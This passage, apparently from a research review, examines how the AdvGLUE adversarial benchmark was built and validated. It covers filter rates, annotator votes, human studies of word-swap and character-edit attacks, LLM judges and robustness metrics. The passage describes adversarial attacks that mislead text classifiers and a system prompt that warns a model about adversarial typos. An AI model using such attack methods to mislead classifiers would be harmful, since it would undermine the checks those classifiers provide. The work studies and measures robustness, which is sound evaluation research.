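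In the main phase, workers labelled attacked examples in batches of ten, all from the same attack. Five workers labelled each example, and it stayed in only if at least four chose its original label.

Workers chose a label for the task, such as positive or negative, so their votes measure validity only in the narrow sense. An edit that garbles a sentence can pass if the label is still obvious. "Far smaller funny" is poor English and changes the meaning, but most readers will still take it as negative. *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024), which proposes a similar benchmark for Tibetan, uses a stricter vote. Annotators rate from 1 to 5 how closely the attacked text matches its source in look and meaning, and an example enters the benchmark only if every annotator gives it a 4 or a 5. *TaeBench* (Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues, 2025), which is for testing toxic language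 detectors, reduces human work by having models annotate first and people verify the quality.

Doubtful items can also pass the worker votes. The two questions about learning MMA at 24 are in AdvGLUE, so at least four workers must have labelled them not equivalent.

About a third of the test set (1,760 of 4,978 items) never went through these filters. Wang and colleagues regarded the distraction attacks as valid by definition, and relied on the original developers' checks for the human-written items from ANLI, CheckList, the stress tests and SQuAD. The five-worker vote therefore provides no evidence that these items are "highly agreed among human annotators", which is how the AdvGLUE website describes each attacked example.

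### Measuring what the filters remove

Wang and colleagues report how often each attack succeeded before and after filtering. Their formula for the attack success rate, as printed, is

ASR = Σ ( **1**[*f*(*A*(*x*)) ≠ *y*] / **1**[*f*(*x*) = *y*] )

where the sum runs over all source examples and **1**[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. This can't be what they computed. Whenever the model was already wrong on the source example, the denominator is 0. Even if the model had been right every time, the sum would be a count of errors and not a share. The intended formula is almost certainly a ratio of two sums:

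ASR = Σ **1**[*f*(*x*) = *y* and *f*(*A*(*x*)) ≠ *y*] / Σ **1**[*f*(*x*) = *y*]

The curated attack success rate has the same denominator, but its numerator counts only errors on attacked examples that survived every filter. The printed formula for it has the same flaw and needs the same repair. The filter rate then follows:

filter rate = 1 − curated ASR / ASR

For TextFooler on SST-2, this is 1 − 8.97/95.38, or about 90.6 percent. Wang and colleagues averaged all three figures over the three surrogates. The highest curated success rate for any attack on any task was 10.45 percent, for T3 on SST-2, where the attack had succeeded on 97.69 percent of the sentences before filtering.

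A low filter rate can come from a tiny sample. AdvFever has the lowest filter rate on SST-2, at 60 percent, but it succeeded on only 0.57 percent of the 872 development set sentences. That is about five successful examples, of which about two survived filtering. The average filter rate for the task, 85.8 percent, still gives AdvFever the same weight as every other attack. The average for the five word-level attacks alone is 89.6 percent.

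### Where the examples were lost

For the word-level attacks, Wang and colleagues reported what share of all successful attacked examples was lost at each stage. The first five columns of figures below are averages over the five attacks. The last column, calculated from those averages, is the percentage of examples that people rejected out of those they saw.

| Task | Lost to the transfer filter | Lost to the fidelity filter | Fewer than four votes agreed | Vote differed from the original label | Kept | Rejected, of those people saw |
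|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 61.5% | 16.0% | 8.1% | 3.9% | 10.4% | 53% |
| MNLI | 41.4% | 39.4% | 8.6% | 5.0% | 5.6% | 71% |
| RTE | 56.0% | 21.4% | 7.1% | 5.9% | 9.5% | 58% |
| QNLI | 63.6% | 18.6% | 9.2% | 3.3% | 5.4% | 70% |
| QQP | 50.7% | 34.0% | 5.7% | 4.7% | 5.0% | 68% |

On SST-2, the two automatic filters removed 77.5 percent of the successful examples. Workers reviewed the remaining 22.5 percent and rejected 53 percent of those, or 12.0 percent of the original total. On MNLI, they reviewed 19.3 percent of the successful examples and rejected 71 percent of those, or 13.6 percent of the original total.

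Wang and colleagues write in their abstract that around 90 percent of attacked examples either change the meaning of the source or mislead human annotators. That figure matches the share of examples removed by all the filters combined, but most of those were removed by the transfer filter, which drops examples that fool one model but not others. An example that fools BERT but not RoBERTa may be perfectly clear to a reader, and no one checked whether it was. In the introduction, they write instead that only around 10 percent of the examples receive four votes for the original label. This is true, but workers never voted on roughly 80 percent of the examples.

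For SST-2, people accepted 10.4 percent of the successful word-level examples, rejected 12.0 percent, and did not read the rest, so roughly 12 to 90 percent would fail the vote. If the unread examples were like the ones people read, the share would be 53 percent. Unread examples with many changed words would probably be rejected more often than that, and those that failed to transfer would probably be rejected less often, so the true share could be above or below 53 percent.

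*Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* repeats the larger number as a fact about attack methods in general and gives it as the reason human annotation is indispensable. The smaller figures are enough to justify human annotation. If people reject between 50 and 70 percent of the sentences that have already passed two automatic filters, a benchmark without human checks would have unreliable labels on most of its items.

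The total filter rate also hides large differences between attacks.

| Attack | SST-2: filter rate | SST-2: rejected, of those people saw | MNLI: filter rate | MNLI: rejected, of those people saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 90.0% | 22% | 87.1% | 35% |
| CompAttack | 86.6% | 50% | 95.5% | 83% |
| BERT-ATTACK | 89.8% | 52% | 96.1% | 80% |
| TextFooler | 90.6% | 63% | 97.6% | 78% |
| SememePSO | 90.7% | 65% | 95.6% | 77% |

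Wang and colleagues use the filter rate to measure how noisy an attack's output is. TextBugger and TextFooler have nearly the same filter rate on SST-2, but their examples were filtered out for different reasons. TextBugger's mostly failed to transfer or changed too many words, while TextFooler's often confused the human readers, who rejected 63 percent of the synonym swaps they saw from TextFooler and 22 percent of the typos from TextBugger. Wang and colleagues' own attack, CompAttack, has the lowest filter rate of the five on SST-2, in large part because it lost the smallest share of examples to the transfer filter.

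The votes also show how often an attack changed the correct label. When at least four workers agreed on the label of a TextBugger example from SST-2, their label differed from the original about 5 percent of the time. Majority votes differed from the official label equally often on unedited SST-2 sentences, so the typos probably changed very few labels. Among examples with the same level of agreement, the workers' label differed from the original in 37 percent of cases for TextFooler on SST-2 and 71 percent for CompAttack on MNLI.

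### Agreement and human accuracy

Wang and colleagues measured agreement among the workers with Fleiss' kappa, a standard statistic for more than two annotators. With five votes on an example there are ten pairs of workers. If all five agree, every pair matches. A four-to-one split leaves six matching pairs, and a three-to-two split leaves four. Let *P* be the share of matching pairs, averaged over all examples, and let *P*ₑ be the share to expect by chance, given how often the workers used each label. Then

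*κ* = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Wang and colleagues follow the convention that values from 0.4 to 0.6 indicate moderate agreement and values from 0.6 to 0.8 substantial agreement. They report that kappa was very low before filtering and near 0.6 afterwards, comparable to the values for well-regarded datasets such as SNLI and ANLI.

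The four-vote rule would have produced much of that rise on its own, because it discards every three-to-two split and so keeps *P* at 0.6 or above among the survivors. Suppose the workers had ignored the sentences and voted by coin toss on a two-label task. Five tosses have 32 equally likely outcomes, of which two are unanimous and ten are four-to-one splits, so 12 pass the filter. If the two labels are equally common among the survivors, *P* is (2 × 1 + 10 × 0.6)/12, or 0.67, and *P*ₑ is 0.5. Kappa is then 0.33, even though the workers agreed only by chance. With three labels, as in MNLI, the same calculation gives 0.45.

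Selection has an even stronger effect on human accuracy. To get this figure, Wang and colleagues took one of the five workers at random, treated that worker's label as the answer, and scored it against the majority label. But at least four of the five labels match the majority on every surviving example, so a random worker is right with a probability of either 0.8 or 1. If *u* is the share of examples with a unanimous vote, the expected score is

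human accuracy = 0.8 + 0.2*u*

The score can hardly fall far below 80 percent, however confusing the sentences are. Even workers who chose labels by coin toss would score 83 percent. The 87 percent score on SST-2 implies that only about a third of the surviving examples had a unanimous vote. Some attacks have scores below 80 percent, which is possible because the calculation draws one worker per example and some samples are very small. AdvFever's 50 percent on SST-2 presumably comes from one match in two sentences.

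The separate check on unedited examples is a more ordinary measurement, since it compares workers with official labels they had no part in setting.

| Task | Human accuracy, filtered attacked examples | Human accuracy, unedited examples | Kappa before filtering | Kappa after filtering | Kappa, unedited examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 87% | 89.2% | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| MNLI | 89% | 80.4% | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
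| RTE | 92% | 85.8% | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| QNLI | 85% | 85.6% | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| QQP | 89% | 86.4% | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.69 |

In the first two columns, people score higher on attacked MNLI, RTE and QQP items than on the clean originals. This is probably not because they understand the attacked items better, but because the first column measures agreement with a vote that had already decided which examples to keep. The worker being scored also cast one of the five votes.

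Kappa before filtering is more informative, because the votes had not yet been used to select examples. Agreement on SST-2 was 0.74 for unedited sentences, 0.50 for TextBugger's examples and 0.20 for TextFooler's. Some of that fall may come from the transfer filter, if it does favour disputed items, but the order of the two attacks matches their rejection rates. The results for QNLI are more worrying. Workers agreed well on its unedited examples but hardly at all on the attacked ones, even when the attack had only added typos (kappa 0.16). After filtering, QNLI's kappa and human accuracy are not far above chance, so four matching votes are weaker evidence of a valid label there than on the other tasks.

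Nangia and Bowman had already shown that selecting examples by annotator agreement can raise measured accuracy substantially, even without an attack. They collected five labels each for up to 500 unedited test examples per task and scored the majority vote against the official labels. Human accuracy was 92.0 percent on matched MNLI and 92.8 percent on mismatched MNLI, and it rose to 98.5 and 99.2 percent when they counted only the examples on which all five workers agreed. On QQP, it rose from 80.4 to 89.4 percent. They explain that requiring a unanimous vote removes both examples that the instructions don't settle and examples that people find hard. BERT's accuracy on matched MNLI also rose, from 86.7 to 96.4 percent, so the selected examples were easier for the model as well.

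Wang and colleagues describe their workers' accuracy on unedited text as comparable to Nangia and Bowman's. For majority votes this holds on QNLI, at 91.0 against 91.2 percent, and roughly on RTE and SST-2. On MNLI their majority vote was 85 percent accurate, seven or eight points below Nangia and Bowman's, although a sample of 100 leaves an error of several points. The majority vote scored between 3.6 and 6.2 points higher than a single worker on every task. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) criticises the human scores for SuperGLUE, GLUE's harder successor, which also come from majority votes. A human score for AdvGLUE that is comparable with a model's would require new workers to label the filtered examples, with the original GLUE labels as the correct answers.

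## Do attacked sentences keep their meaning and label?

AdvGLUE's workers judged only which label fits each attacked example. Other researchers have asked readers whether text edited by the same attack programs still means the same thing, or whether a person could have written it. Papers often treat these three properties as one, but a sentence can have one without the others. Morris and colleagues point out that changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps a passage's meaning but changes its label if the task is to tell modern English from Early Modern English. More often, the meaning changes but the label stays the same, as in "far smaller funny". A misspelt sentence can keep its meaning and label and still look obviously tampered with.

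Strictly, a classification test set only needs attacked sentences to keep their labels. If people still call the edited sentence negative, a model that answers "positive" is wrong, even if the sentence is badly written. Keeping the meaning matters more in inference and fact-checking, where the label depends on details. It also matters if the builders want to claim that a model fails on paraphrases, because a model that changes its answer when the meaning changes may be responding to the new content.

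Attacked text should look natural when a benchmark is meant to support claims about real attackers. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) gives the example of a phishing email that gets past a filter but may still make the recipient suspicious because its wording is awkward. Natural wording matters less in some other settings. Morris and colleagues note that people who share pirated documents know that someone has altered the file and don't mind.

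### Ratings of meaning

Morris and colleagues showed raters each source text with its attacked version and asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They avoided asking whether the texts were "similar", because two long passages that differ in a few words are similar even if those words reverse the point. They set the pass mark at an average of 4 ("agree"). TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70. Readers also picked out TextFooler's short film reviews from a mix of real and altered ones with 69.2 percent accuracy, which is better than chance.

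They then used human ratings to choose the tighter similarity thresholds described earlier. With these thresholds, TextFooler's success rate on five datasets fell from between 85.0 and 95.1 percent to between 5.3 and 14.8 percent. On the three review datasets that raters checked, the average score for meaning rose to between 3.94 and 4.18, though an average of about 4 doesn't guarantee that every review passes. The other two datasets, the inference sets SNLI and MNLI, had no human ratings, so the success rates there may still include examples whose meaning had changed.

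In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) studied single word swaps instead of whole texts because they suspected that readers of long documents overlook small changes. For each of four attacks on BERT, crowd workers rated 100 word pairs without context and another 100 with a few words of context. They rated how much they agreed that the swap preserves the meaning on a scale from 1 to 7, where 5 means "somewhat agree".

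| Attack | Source of substitutes | Average score, word pair alone | Average score, in context | Scored above 5 in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Word embeddings | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | WordNet | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-ATTACK | BERT | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | BERT | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% |

The drop for PWWS again shows the problem of word senses, because a thesaurus entry that looks reasonable by itself is often wrong for the sentence. BAE has the strictest sentence-similarity threshold of the four and the worst scores, so a high automatic similarity score does not guarantee that the new word means the same as the old one.

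Most attacks change several words, and Hauser and colleagues count an attack as valid only if every swap is. They estimate the share of valid attacks as

*P*(valid) = Σ *p*(*i*) · *q*<sup>*i*</sup>

where *p*(*i*) is the share of attacks that change *i* words and *q* is the share of single swaps that readers accept. With TextFooler's *q* of 0.24, an attack that changes one word has a 24 percent chance of being valid, and an attack that changes three has a chance of about 1 percent. The total comes to around 4 percent for TextFooler and around 1 percent for BAE, which is the basis for the paper's claim that 96 to 99 percent of attacks do not preserve meaning.

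The formula assumes that the swaps in a sentence are independent. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that they are not, but argue that the estimate is probably too high, partly because readers are less likely to accept a sentence with several changes. The estimate could also be too low, because some sentences have many good synonyms and others have few, so acceptable swaps may cluster in the same sentences. If they clustered strongly, the true share for TextFooler would be closer to 24 percent than to 4, which would still be poor for a program that is supposed to paraphrase.

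Hauser and colleagues also blocked many of the attacks by training BERT on random swaps of related words. On Yelp business reviews, this alone cut TextFooler's success rate from 90.5 to 29.8 percent. They conclude that the attacks work mainly by giving the model text unlike anything in its training data. They may well be right, but a clumsy review that everyone can see is negative is still a reasonable test item.

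### Labels survive more often than meaning

Dyrmishi and colleagues ran a much larger study and also asked participants about labels. They attacked sentiment classifiers with nine word-swapping programs and showed the resulting texts to 378 adults in an online questionnaire. Each participant first read five attacked texts and five unrelated originals, each 50 words or fewer. They labelled each text positive or negative and said whether they thought a computer had altered it. Later they saw attacked texts beside their sources and rated how well the meaning was preserved, from 1 (no) to 4 (yes).

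| Attack | Correct label | Meaning preserved (1–4) | Suspected of alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGA | 87.5% | 2.58 | 59.1% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 2.09 | 63.9% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 | 61.5% |
| FGA (a faster GeneticAttack) | 84.2% | 2.67 | 46.5% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 2.09 | 65.5% |
| BERT-ATTACK | 71.1% | 2.07 | 63.9% |
| SememePSO | 63.5% | 1.99 | 68.5% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.70 | 50.6% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 1.70 | 55.9% |
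| All attacks | 71.9% | 2.11 | 60.3% |
| Unedited originals | 88.8% | – | 21.4% |

For the top four attacks, the share of correct labels did not differ significantly from that for unedited text. For BAE and CLARE, which take their substitutes from a language model, it was not far above chance. Those two also raised less suspicion than most of the others. A word to which a language model assigns a high probability reads smoothly in the sentence, but it can still reverse the meaning, such as by turning a complaint into a compliment.

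In a study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, participants mislabelled 28 percent of the attacked examples and 11 percent of the originals. The attacks therefore account for about 17 of the 28 percentage points, though the researchers say they changed people's understanding of all 28 percent.

Hauser and colleagues estimate that about 4 percent of TextFooler's attacks preserve meaning, while readers in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study gave 86 percent of its examples the correct label. The studies used different texts and attacked different models, but their results are compatible because a review can lose much of its meaning and still be clearly negative. The 86 percent figure is more relevant for a sentiment test set.

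It is harder to reconcile with AdvGLUE, whose workers rejected 63 percent of the TextFooler sentences they saw from SST-2. The rule requiring four votes out of five explains little of the gap, because five independent readers who were each right 86 percent of the time would give at least four correct votes on about 85 percent of sentences. A likelier reason is that AdvGLUE's workers saw only sentences that had already fooled three models, and these may have included a higher share of bad ones.

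Dyrmishi and colleagues sampled attacks of all sizes, up to those that changed 40 percent of the words. Larger edits made texts less clear and more suspicious, but the number of changed words had no detectable effect on whether readers chose the correct label. If that holds for AdvGLUE's sentences, its limit of changing 15 percent of the words makes the examples clearer and less suspicious but does little to keep their labels correct.

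### Can people write better swaps?

Word-swapping programs may damage texts so often because the programs are flawed or because the task is too hard. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, tested this by giving the task to people. They asked 43 crowd workers to change single words in film reviews until a RoBERTa classifier got the sentiment wrong, while keeping the sentiment and grammar intact. The workers saw the model's confidence after every change, and they made it misclassify 48.8 percent of 170 reviews. Four attack programs then altered the same reviews, and a new group of people rated the sentiment of all the results.

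| Who made the swaps | Fooled the model | Kept the sentiment, when the model was fooled | Kept the sentiment, when it was not |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 90% |
| GeneticAttack | 38.2% | 86% | 98% |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 97% |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | One review only |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | None |

People did worse than every program at preserving the sentiment. Among the examples that did preserve it, theirs looked about as natural as the programs'. People also needed far fewer queries to the model, averaging 10.9 per success, compared with 515 for TextFooler and about 141,000 for SememePSO. In *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022) later found that people had chosen closer synonyms than every program except GeneticAttack. But they studied only the examples that had kept their sentiment,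 so the finding does not cover the 42 percent of successes that had lost it.

The table's last two columns show that examples that fooled the model had lost their sentiment more often than examples that did not, wherever there were enough failed attacks to compare. This fits the suspicion that AdvGLUE's transfer filter favours invalid examples.

The high figures for the programs are partly due to the length of the reviews. One reviewer complained of "one of the dullest movies" ever made, and TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest". Raters still gave the review the lowest sentiment score because the rest of the text was still scathing. A single sentence from SST-2 may contain no other clue to its sentiment. The analysis also leaves out 80 texts whose ratings averaged exactly 3, the midpoint of the scale. Some of these may be attacked reviews whose sentiment had become unclear, and counting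 them as failures would lower the percentages.

### Fact-checking, where every word counts

Small changes in meaning are more likely to change the correct label in misinformation detection than in sentiment analysis. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition at the 2024 CLEF conference in which six teams attacked classifiers that detect misinformation. The organisers ranked the teams by an automatic score, the product of three parts: whether the classifier's answer changed (0 or 1), how similar the original and attacked texts were in meaning, and how similar they were letter by letter. BLEURT, a trained model that compares two texts, measured the similarity in meaning.

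The organisers then took 100 successful attacks per team from the fact-checking task, where a model decides whether evidence supports a claim. Two people judged whether each edited text kept the meaning of the original, and a third settled disagreements. Agreement between the first two was moderate (kappa 0.52). Every column in the table except the leaderboard place refers to this task and one classifier, a RoBERTa model trained to resist attacks. The last column is the success rate multiplied by the share of attacks judged to have kept the meaning.

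| Team and main type of edit | Leaderboard place | Changed the model's answer | Automatic meaning score | Meaning kept, according to people | Succeeded and kept the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SINAI (look-alike characters) | 6 | 50% | 0.89 | 99% | 50% |
| MMU_NLP (look-alike characters, word swaps) | 5 | 68% | 0.78 | 96% | 65% |
| TurQUaz (look-alike characters, added spaces) | 3 | 100% | 0.75 | 62% | 62% |
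| Palöri (word swaps) | 4 | 100% | 0.68 | 14% | 14% |
| OpenFact (word swaps) | 1 | 100% | 0.82 | 11% | 11% |
| TextTrojaners (word swaps and deletions) | 2 | 100% | 0.84 | 7% | 7% |

The human ranking nearly reverses the leaderboard. OpenFact won and had a higher automatic meaning score than TurQUaz, but people accepted 11 percent of its examples, compared with 62 percent of TurQUaz's.

*OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues, 2024) reports automatic meaning scores of 0.68 to 0.86 for the team's edited sentences, but people accepted 11% of them. When the team read a sample of its own edits, about half had introduced false information, such as "Teck was a professional athlete" becoming "Teck was a professional maid". About a quarter had negated the original, such as "Grease did not have a soundtrack" becoming "Grease did include a soundtrack".

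They offer two explanations. BLEURT may be less sensitive to such changes than a human reader, and it scores a long text by comparing it sentence by sentence and averaging the scores. If an attack reverses the meaning of one sentence out of six, and that sentence scores 0.1 while the other five score 1, the average is 0.85, and the text appears to be a close paraphrase.

The organisers chose fact-checking because small changes matter there, so the 11 percent is not a general rate for word swaps. It also measures meaning rather than labels, and turning one false claim into another changes the meaning but leaves the label correct. Still, the inference tasks in AdvGLUE are more like fact-checking than like film reviews, and a similarity score is an especially poor guide for them.

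### Which attacks survive strict checking

Word swaps can still produce valid attacks. Morris and colleagues' tightened attack found cases such as "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", which the classifier correctly labelled negative but labelled positive when "film" became "films". The tightened attack produced 825 successful examples from 9,595 short reviews, compared with 7,382 for the original TextFooler. A yield of 825 is low for an attacker but reasonable for a benchmark builder, who needs some hundreds of good items and can discard the rest.

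The tight thresholds also discard some good swaps. Hauser and colleagues found that readers accept swaps more often as similarity scores rise, but also accept a fair number well below Morris and colleagues' cut-offs. The success rate under those cut-offs therefore probably understates how many valid attacks exist, and people have to find the others by reading.

Typos and other character edits do best in human checks. AdvGLUE's workers rejected far fewer of TextBugger's typos than of TextFooler's synonyms, and the two teams with the highest human scores in the 2024 competition both used look-alike characters. Readers can recover the original word from a misspelling but not from a wrong synonym. Some researchers now assume that character edits preserve the label. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), a study of language models as judges of bias, adds spelling and punctuation errors to texts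 and keeps the original labels without checking each item, which it lists as a limitation. TurQUaz's 62 percent shows that the assumption can fail, since splitting words made some of its sentences meaningless.

An edit can keep the meaning and still be easy to notice. The annotators in the study by Przybyła and colleagues saw the differences highlighted, so the 99 percent shows only that they could still understand the text. It does not support the paper's suggestion that look-alike characters deceived their eyes. Dyrmishi and colleagues left character edits out of their study because readers notice them easily and a spelling checker can often undo them.

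Synonym swaps can be harder to spot, at least in long documents. In *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), which tests attacks on automated peer review, readers had trouble finding synonym swaps in research papers even after being warned that the text had been altered. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' study, which used short texts, people who knew how many words had changed found about half of the changed words.

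### Language models as judges

Human checking is slow, and similarity scores miss the changes that matter most, so benchmark builders have begun to use language models to check attacked sentences. The older approach is to train a classifier on human judgements. For their benchmark of toxic language, Zhu and colleagues had people label about 3,400 attacked examples for toxicity and naturalness. They then trained one model to judge toxicity and another to judge naturalness, and used both to filter the remaining 940,000 examples.

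More recent work prompts a general-purpose model instead. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, reword questions to make a model give answers that its source documents don't support. They accept a reworded question *q*′ only if a judge model finds that it follows from the original *q* and that *q* follows from it:

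Eq(*q*, *q*′) = Entail(*q* ⇒ *q*′) ∧ Entail(*q*′ ⇒ *q*)

Requiring each sentence to imply the other would catch the change from "a kid is running" to "a girl is running", since the first sentence doesn't imply the second. One of the attacks also uses an equivalence judge to guide its search. This favors edits that the judge wrongly marks as equivalent, just as older attacks favor edits with misleadingly high similarity scores.

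High agreement between a judge model and people can be very weak evidence that the judge detects changes in meaning. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that its judge model agreed with people 94 percent of the time on whether an edit to a benchmark question had preserved the question's meaning. But the judge found only five failures in 2,400 edited questions. When almost all edits preserve meaning, a judge that approved every one without reading it would also agree with people most of the time. For paraphrases, the paper also reports a kappa of 0.68 on a five-point scale, though it warns that such statistics become unstable when nearly all ratings are the same.

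A better test includes many bad edits. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) checks two judge models on 529 edited reviews, each meant to change the opinion of either the food or the service. According to human labels, 89 of the edits failed. The paper accepts an edit only if both judges approve it. This rule rejected 84 percent of the failed edits, and 94 percent of the edits it accepted were correct, up from 83 percent before filtering. It also rejected half of the correct edits, partly over fluency and other changes in meaning that the human labels did not cover. When the researchers planted errors, at most 10 percent of garbled texts and changed occupations got past both judges, so a similar pair would probably have caught the athlete who became a maid. Minor changes of fact passed between 52 and 88 percent of the time because the rule is designed to allow them.

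The 94 percent depends on how many bad edits were in the batch. AdvGLUE's workers rejected more than half of the word-level examples that reached them. If 60 of every 100 examples were invalid and the judges made errors at the same rates, they would accept about 20 valid examples and 10 invalid ones. A third of the accepted examples would have the wrong label, so people would still need to read them.

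## Assembling the test set and scoring a model on it

Wang and colleagues' AdvGLUE test set has 4,978 items. The distractions and human-written items, which did not go through the five-worker vote, make up 35 percent of the set.

| Type of item | Test items | Share | AdvGLUE's own vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos (TextBugger) | 933 | 18.7% | Yes |
| Synonyms from embeddings (TextFooler) | 431 | 8.7% | Yes |
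| Substitutes from HowNet (SememePSO) | 496 | 10.0% | Yes |
| Substitutes from BERT (BERT-ATTACK) | 324 | 6.5% | Yes |
| Combined edits (CompAttack) | 362 | 7.3% | Yes |
| Rewritten sentences (SCPN, T3, AdvFever) | 672 | 13.5% | Yes |
| Distractions | 1,013 | 20.3% | No |
| CheckList | 303 | 6.1% | No |
| Stress tests (numerical reasoning) | 194 | 3.9% | No |
| ANLI | 193 | 3.9% | No |
| SQuAD distractors | 57 | 1.1% | No |

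The share without a vote varies by task. It is 15 percent on QQP, which has no distractions, and 41 percent on MNLI.

To merge the parts, the team calculated the average number of items per filtered attack, then drew that many from each unfiltered source, with the same mix of labels. This rule sets only the size of the added parts, so the filtered attacks still contribute unequal amounts, although the team writes that every attack contributes a similar amount. On MNLI, typos supply 402 items and TextFooler's synonyms only 69, because far more of the typos survived filtering. This imbalance favors models that handle typos well over those that handle synonyms well. Distractions make up a fifth of the whole set, apparently because they combine two methods and so received two shares.

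The human-written items differ in kind from the rest. CheckList includes tests of negation and the order of events, such as "I think this movie is perfect, but I used to think it was annoying." The stress tests include arithmetic, such as a puzzle about how long two people need to clean a house. ANLI includes hypotheses like "Filipcikova lives in Italy", about a Slovakian fashion model who has appeared on the cover of Vogue Italia. The SQuAD items pair a question with a sentence that only resembles an answer. For example, a question about the day of the Super Bowl is paired with a sentence about the "Champ Bowl". The correct label for all 57 SQuAD items is that the sentence does not answer the question, so a model that always gave that label would get every one right.

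Because these 747 items have no source example in GLUE, an error on one of them can't show that an edit changed the model's answer. A model that fails the cleaning puzzle, for example, may just be bad at arithmetic. About 15 percent of the test set therefore measures how well a model handles hard material, and the overall score mixes this with the model's sensitivity to edits.

### The public part and the hidden part

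Wang and colleagues randomly assigned 90 percent of the source examples to the test set and the rest to a public development set, then placed each attacked example in the same set as its source. They divided the human-written items at random in the same proportion.

Splitting by source matters because one source can appear several times. For example, one QNLI question asks for the population of the Dutch Republic before an emigration. In one attacked version, TextBugger split "huge" into "hu ge" in the accompanying sentence, and in another, a random web address follows the question. If the team had shuffled the attacked examples before splitting them, one version could have ended up in the public part and the other in the hidden part, and developers could have tuned their models on near-copies of test items.

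Wang and colleagues' development set has 738 items: 148 each for SST-2 and QNLI, 78 for QQP, 81 for RTE, and 121 matched and 162 mismatched items for MNLI. At first it included only the attacked text and the label. In March 2023 the team added a version that also includes the name of the attack and the original sentence, according to AdvGLUE's website. Developers who submitted a model through CodaLab for evaluation on the hidden test set received a score for each type of attack. In January 2024 the team published the annotated test set, along with the unedited GLUE development items. Anyone can now compare a model's answers to the original and attacked versions of a sentence, but newer models may have been trained on the test items.

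### Robust accuracy and performance drop

Robust accuracy and performance drop (benign accuracy minus robust accuracy) can rank two models in opposite orders. In this invented example, each model answers 100 source examples and one attacked version of each.

| Model | Benign accuracy | Robust accuracy | Performance drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 70% | 25 points |
| B | 78% | 65% | 13 points |

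Model A classifies more of the attacked examples correctly, but model B's accuracy drops less. Model A is the better choice for someone who has to classify manipulated reviews. The drop in accuracy comes closer to isolating the effect of the edits, but it favours weak models, which have less accuracy to lose. A program that always answers "positive" would score 50.9 percent on the SST-2 development set in GLUE and 58.5 percent on the SST-2 test items in AdvGLUE, because the AdvGLUE items include a larger share of positive sentences. Its performance drop would be minus 7.5 points, better than any real model's.

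In the AdvGLUE results, RoBERTa averages 91.44 on GLUE and 50.21 on AdvGLUE, a drop of 41.23 points. A version trained with FreeLB, a method meant to increase robustness, averages 92.28 and 50.47, a drop of 41.81. The FreeLB version scores slightly higher on both benchmarks but looks worse if the models are compared by drop.

A drop in accuracy also hides changes that cancel out. If a model gets 80 of 100 source examples right and 70 of their attacked versions, the edits may have only turned ten correct answers into errors, or they may have turned 25 correct answers into errors and 15 errors into correct answers. The model is much less stable in the second case, but only comparing each source example with its attacked version reveals the difference. The attack success rate, as defined earlier, counts only the correct answers that were lost. *DecodingTrust* uses the term more loosely for AdvGLUE++,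 where it equals 1 minus robust accuracy and so includes mistakes the model would have made anyway.

Averages across tasks need the same care. Wang and colleagues average five task scores with equal weight, so one RTE item counts about six times as much as one MNLI item. Their MNLI score is the mean of the scores on the matched and mismatched parts. Their QQP score is the mean of accuracy and F1, which here combines the share of equivalent pairs a model finds with how often it is right when it calls a pair equivalent. F1 is useful because 70.4 percent of the QQP test items are "not equivalent", so a program that always gave that answer would have 70.4 percent accuracy but an F1 of zero. *DecodingTrust* leaves out F1 and averages six accuracies, counting the two parts of MNLI separately. This method lowers ELECTRA's average on AdvGLUE from 41.69 to 39.23 for the same answers.

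### Scoring a model that writes its answer

A classifier such as BERT has one output for each permitted label, so it always gives a valid answer. An instruction-tuned model can write anything. Testing it requires a prompt template, which is a fixed request with a slot for the test item, and a rule for turning the reply into a label.

*DecodingTrust* tested the March 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For MNLI, the prompt asks whether the premise entails the hypothesis and requests exactly "yes", "maybe" or "no", which correspond to entailment, neutral and contradiction. The researchers compared three templates. Template 1 has a basic task description and a basic system prompt (text that a developer places before the user's message). Template 2 has a more instructive task description. In Template 3, the system prompt warns that an adversary may have added typos, grammatical errors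 or synonyms, and tells the model to try to ignore them.

The table gives average accuracy over the six parts and the share of non-answers, meaning replies outside the permitted labels. Each drop is the difference between the two averages. For GPT-4 with Template 1 and GPT-3.5 with Template 2, *DecodingTrust* reports slightly smaller drops (8.97 and 10.17), which do not match its own averages.

| Model and template | Benign accuracy | Robust accuracy | Performance drop | Non-answers, unedited text | Non-answers, attacked text |
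|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Template 1 | 87.61% | 78.18% | 9.43 | 0.25% | 0.24% |
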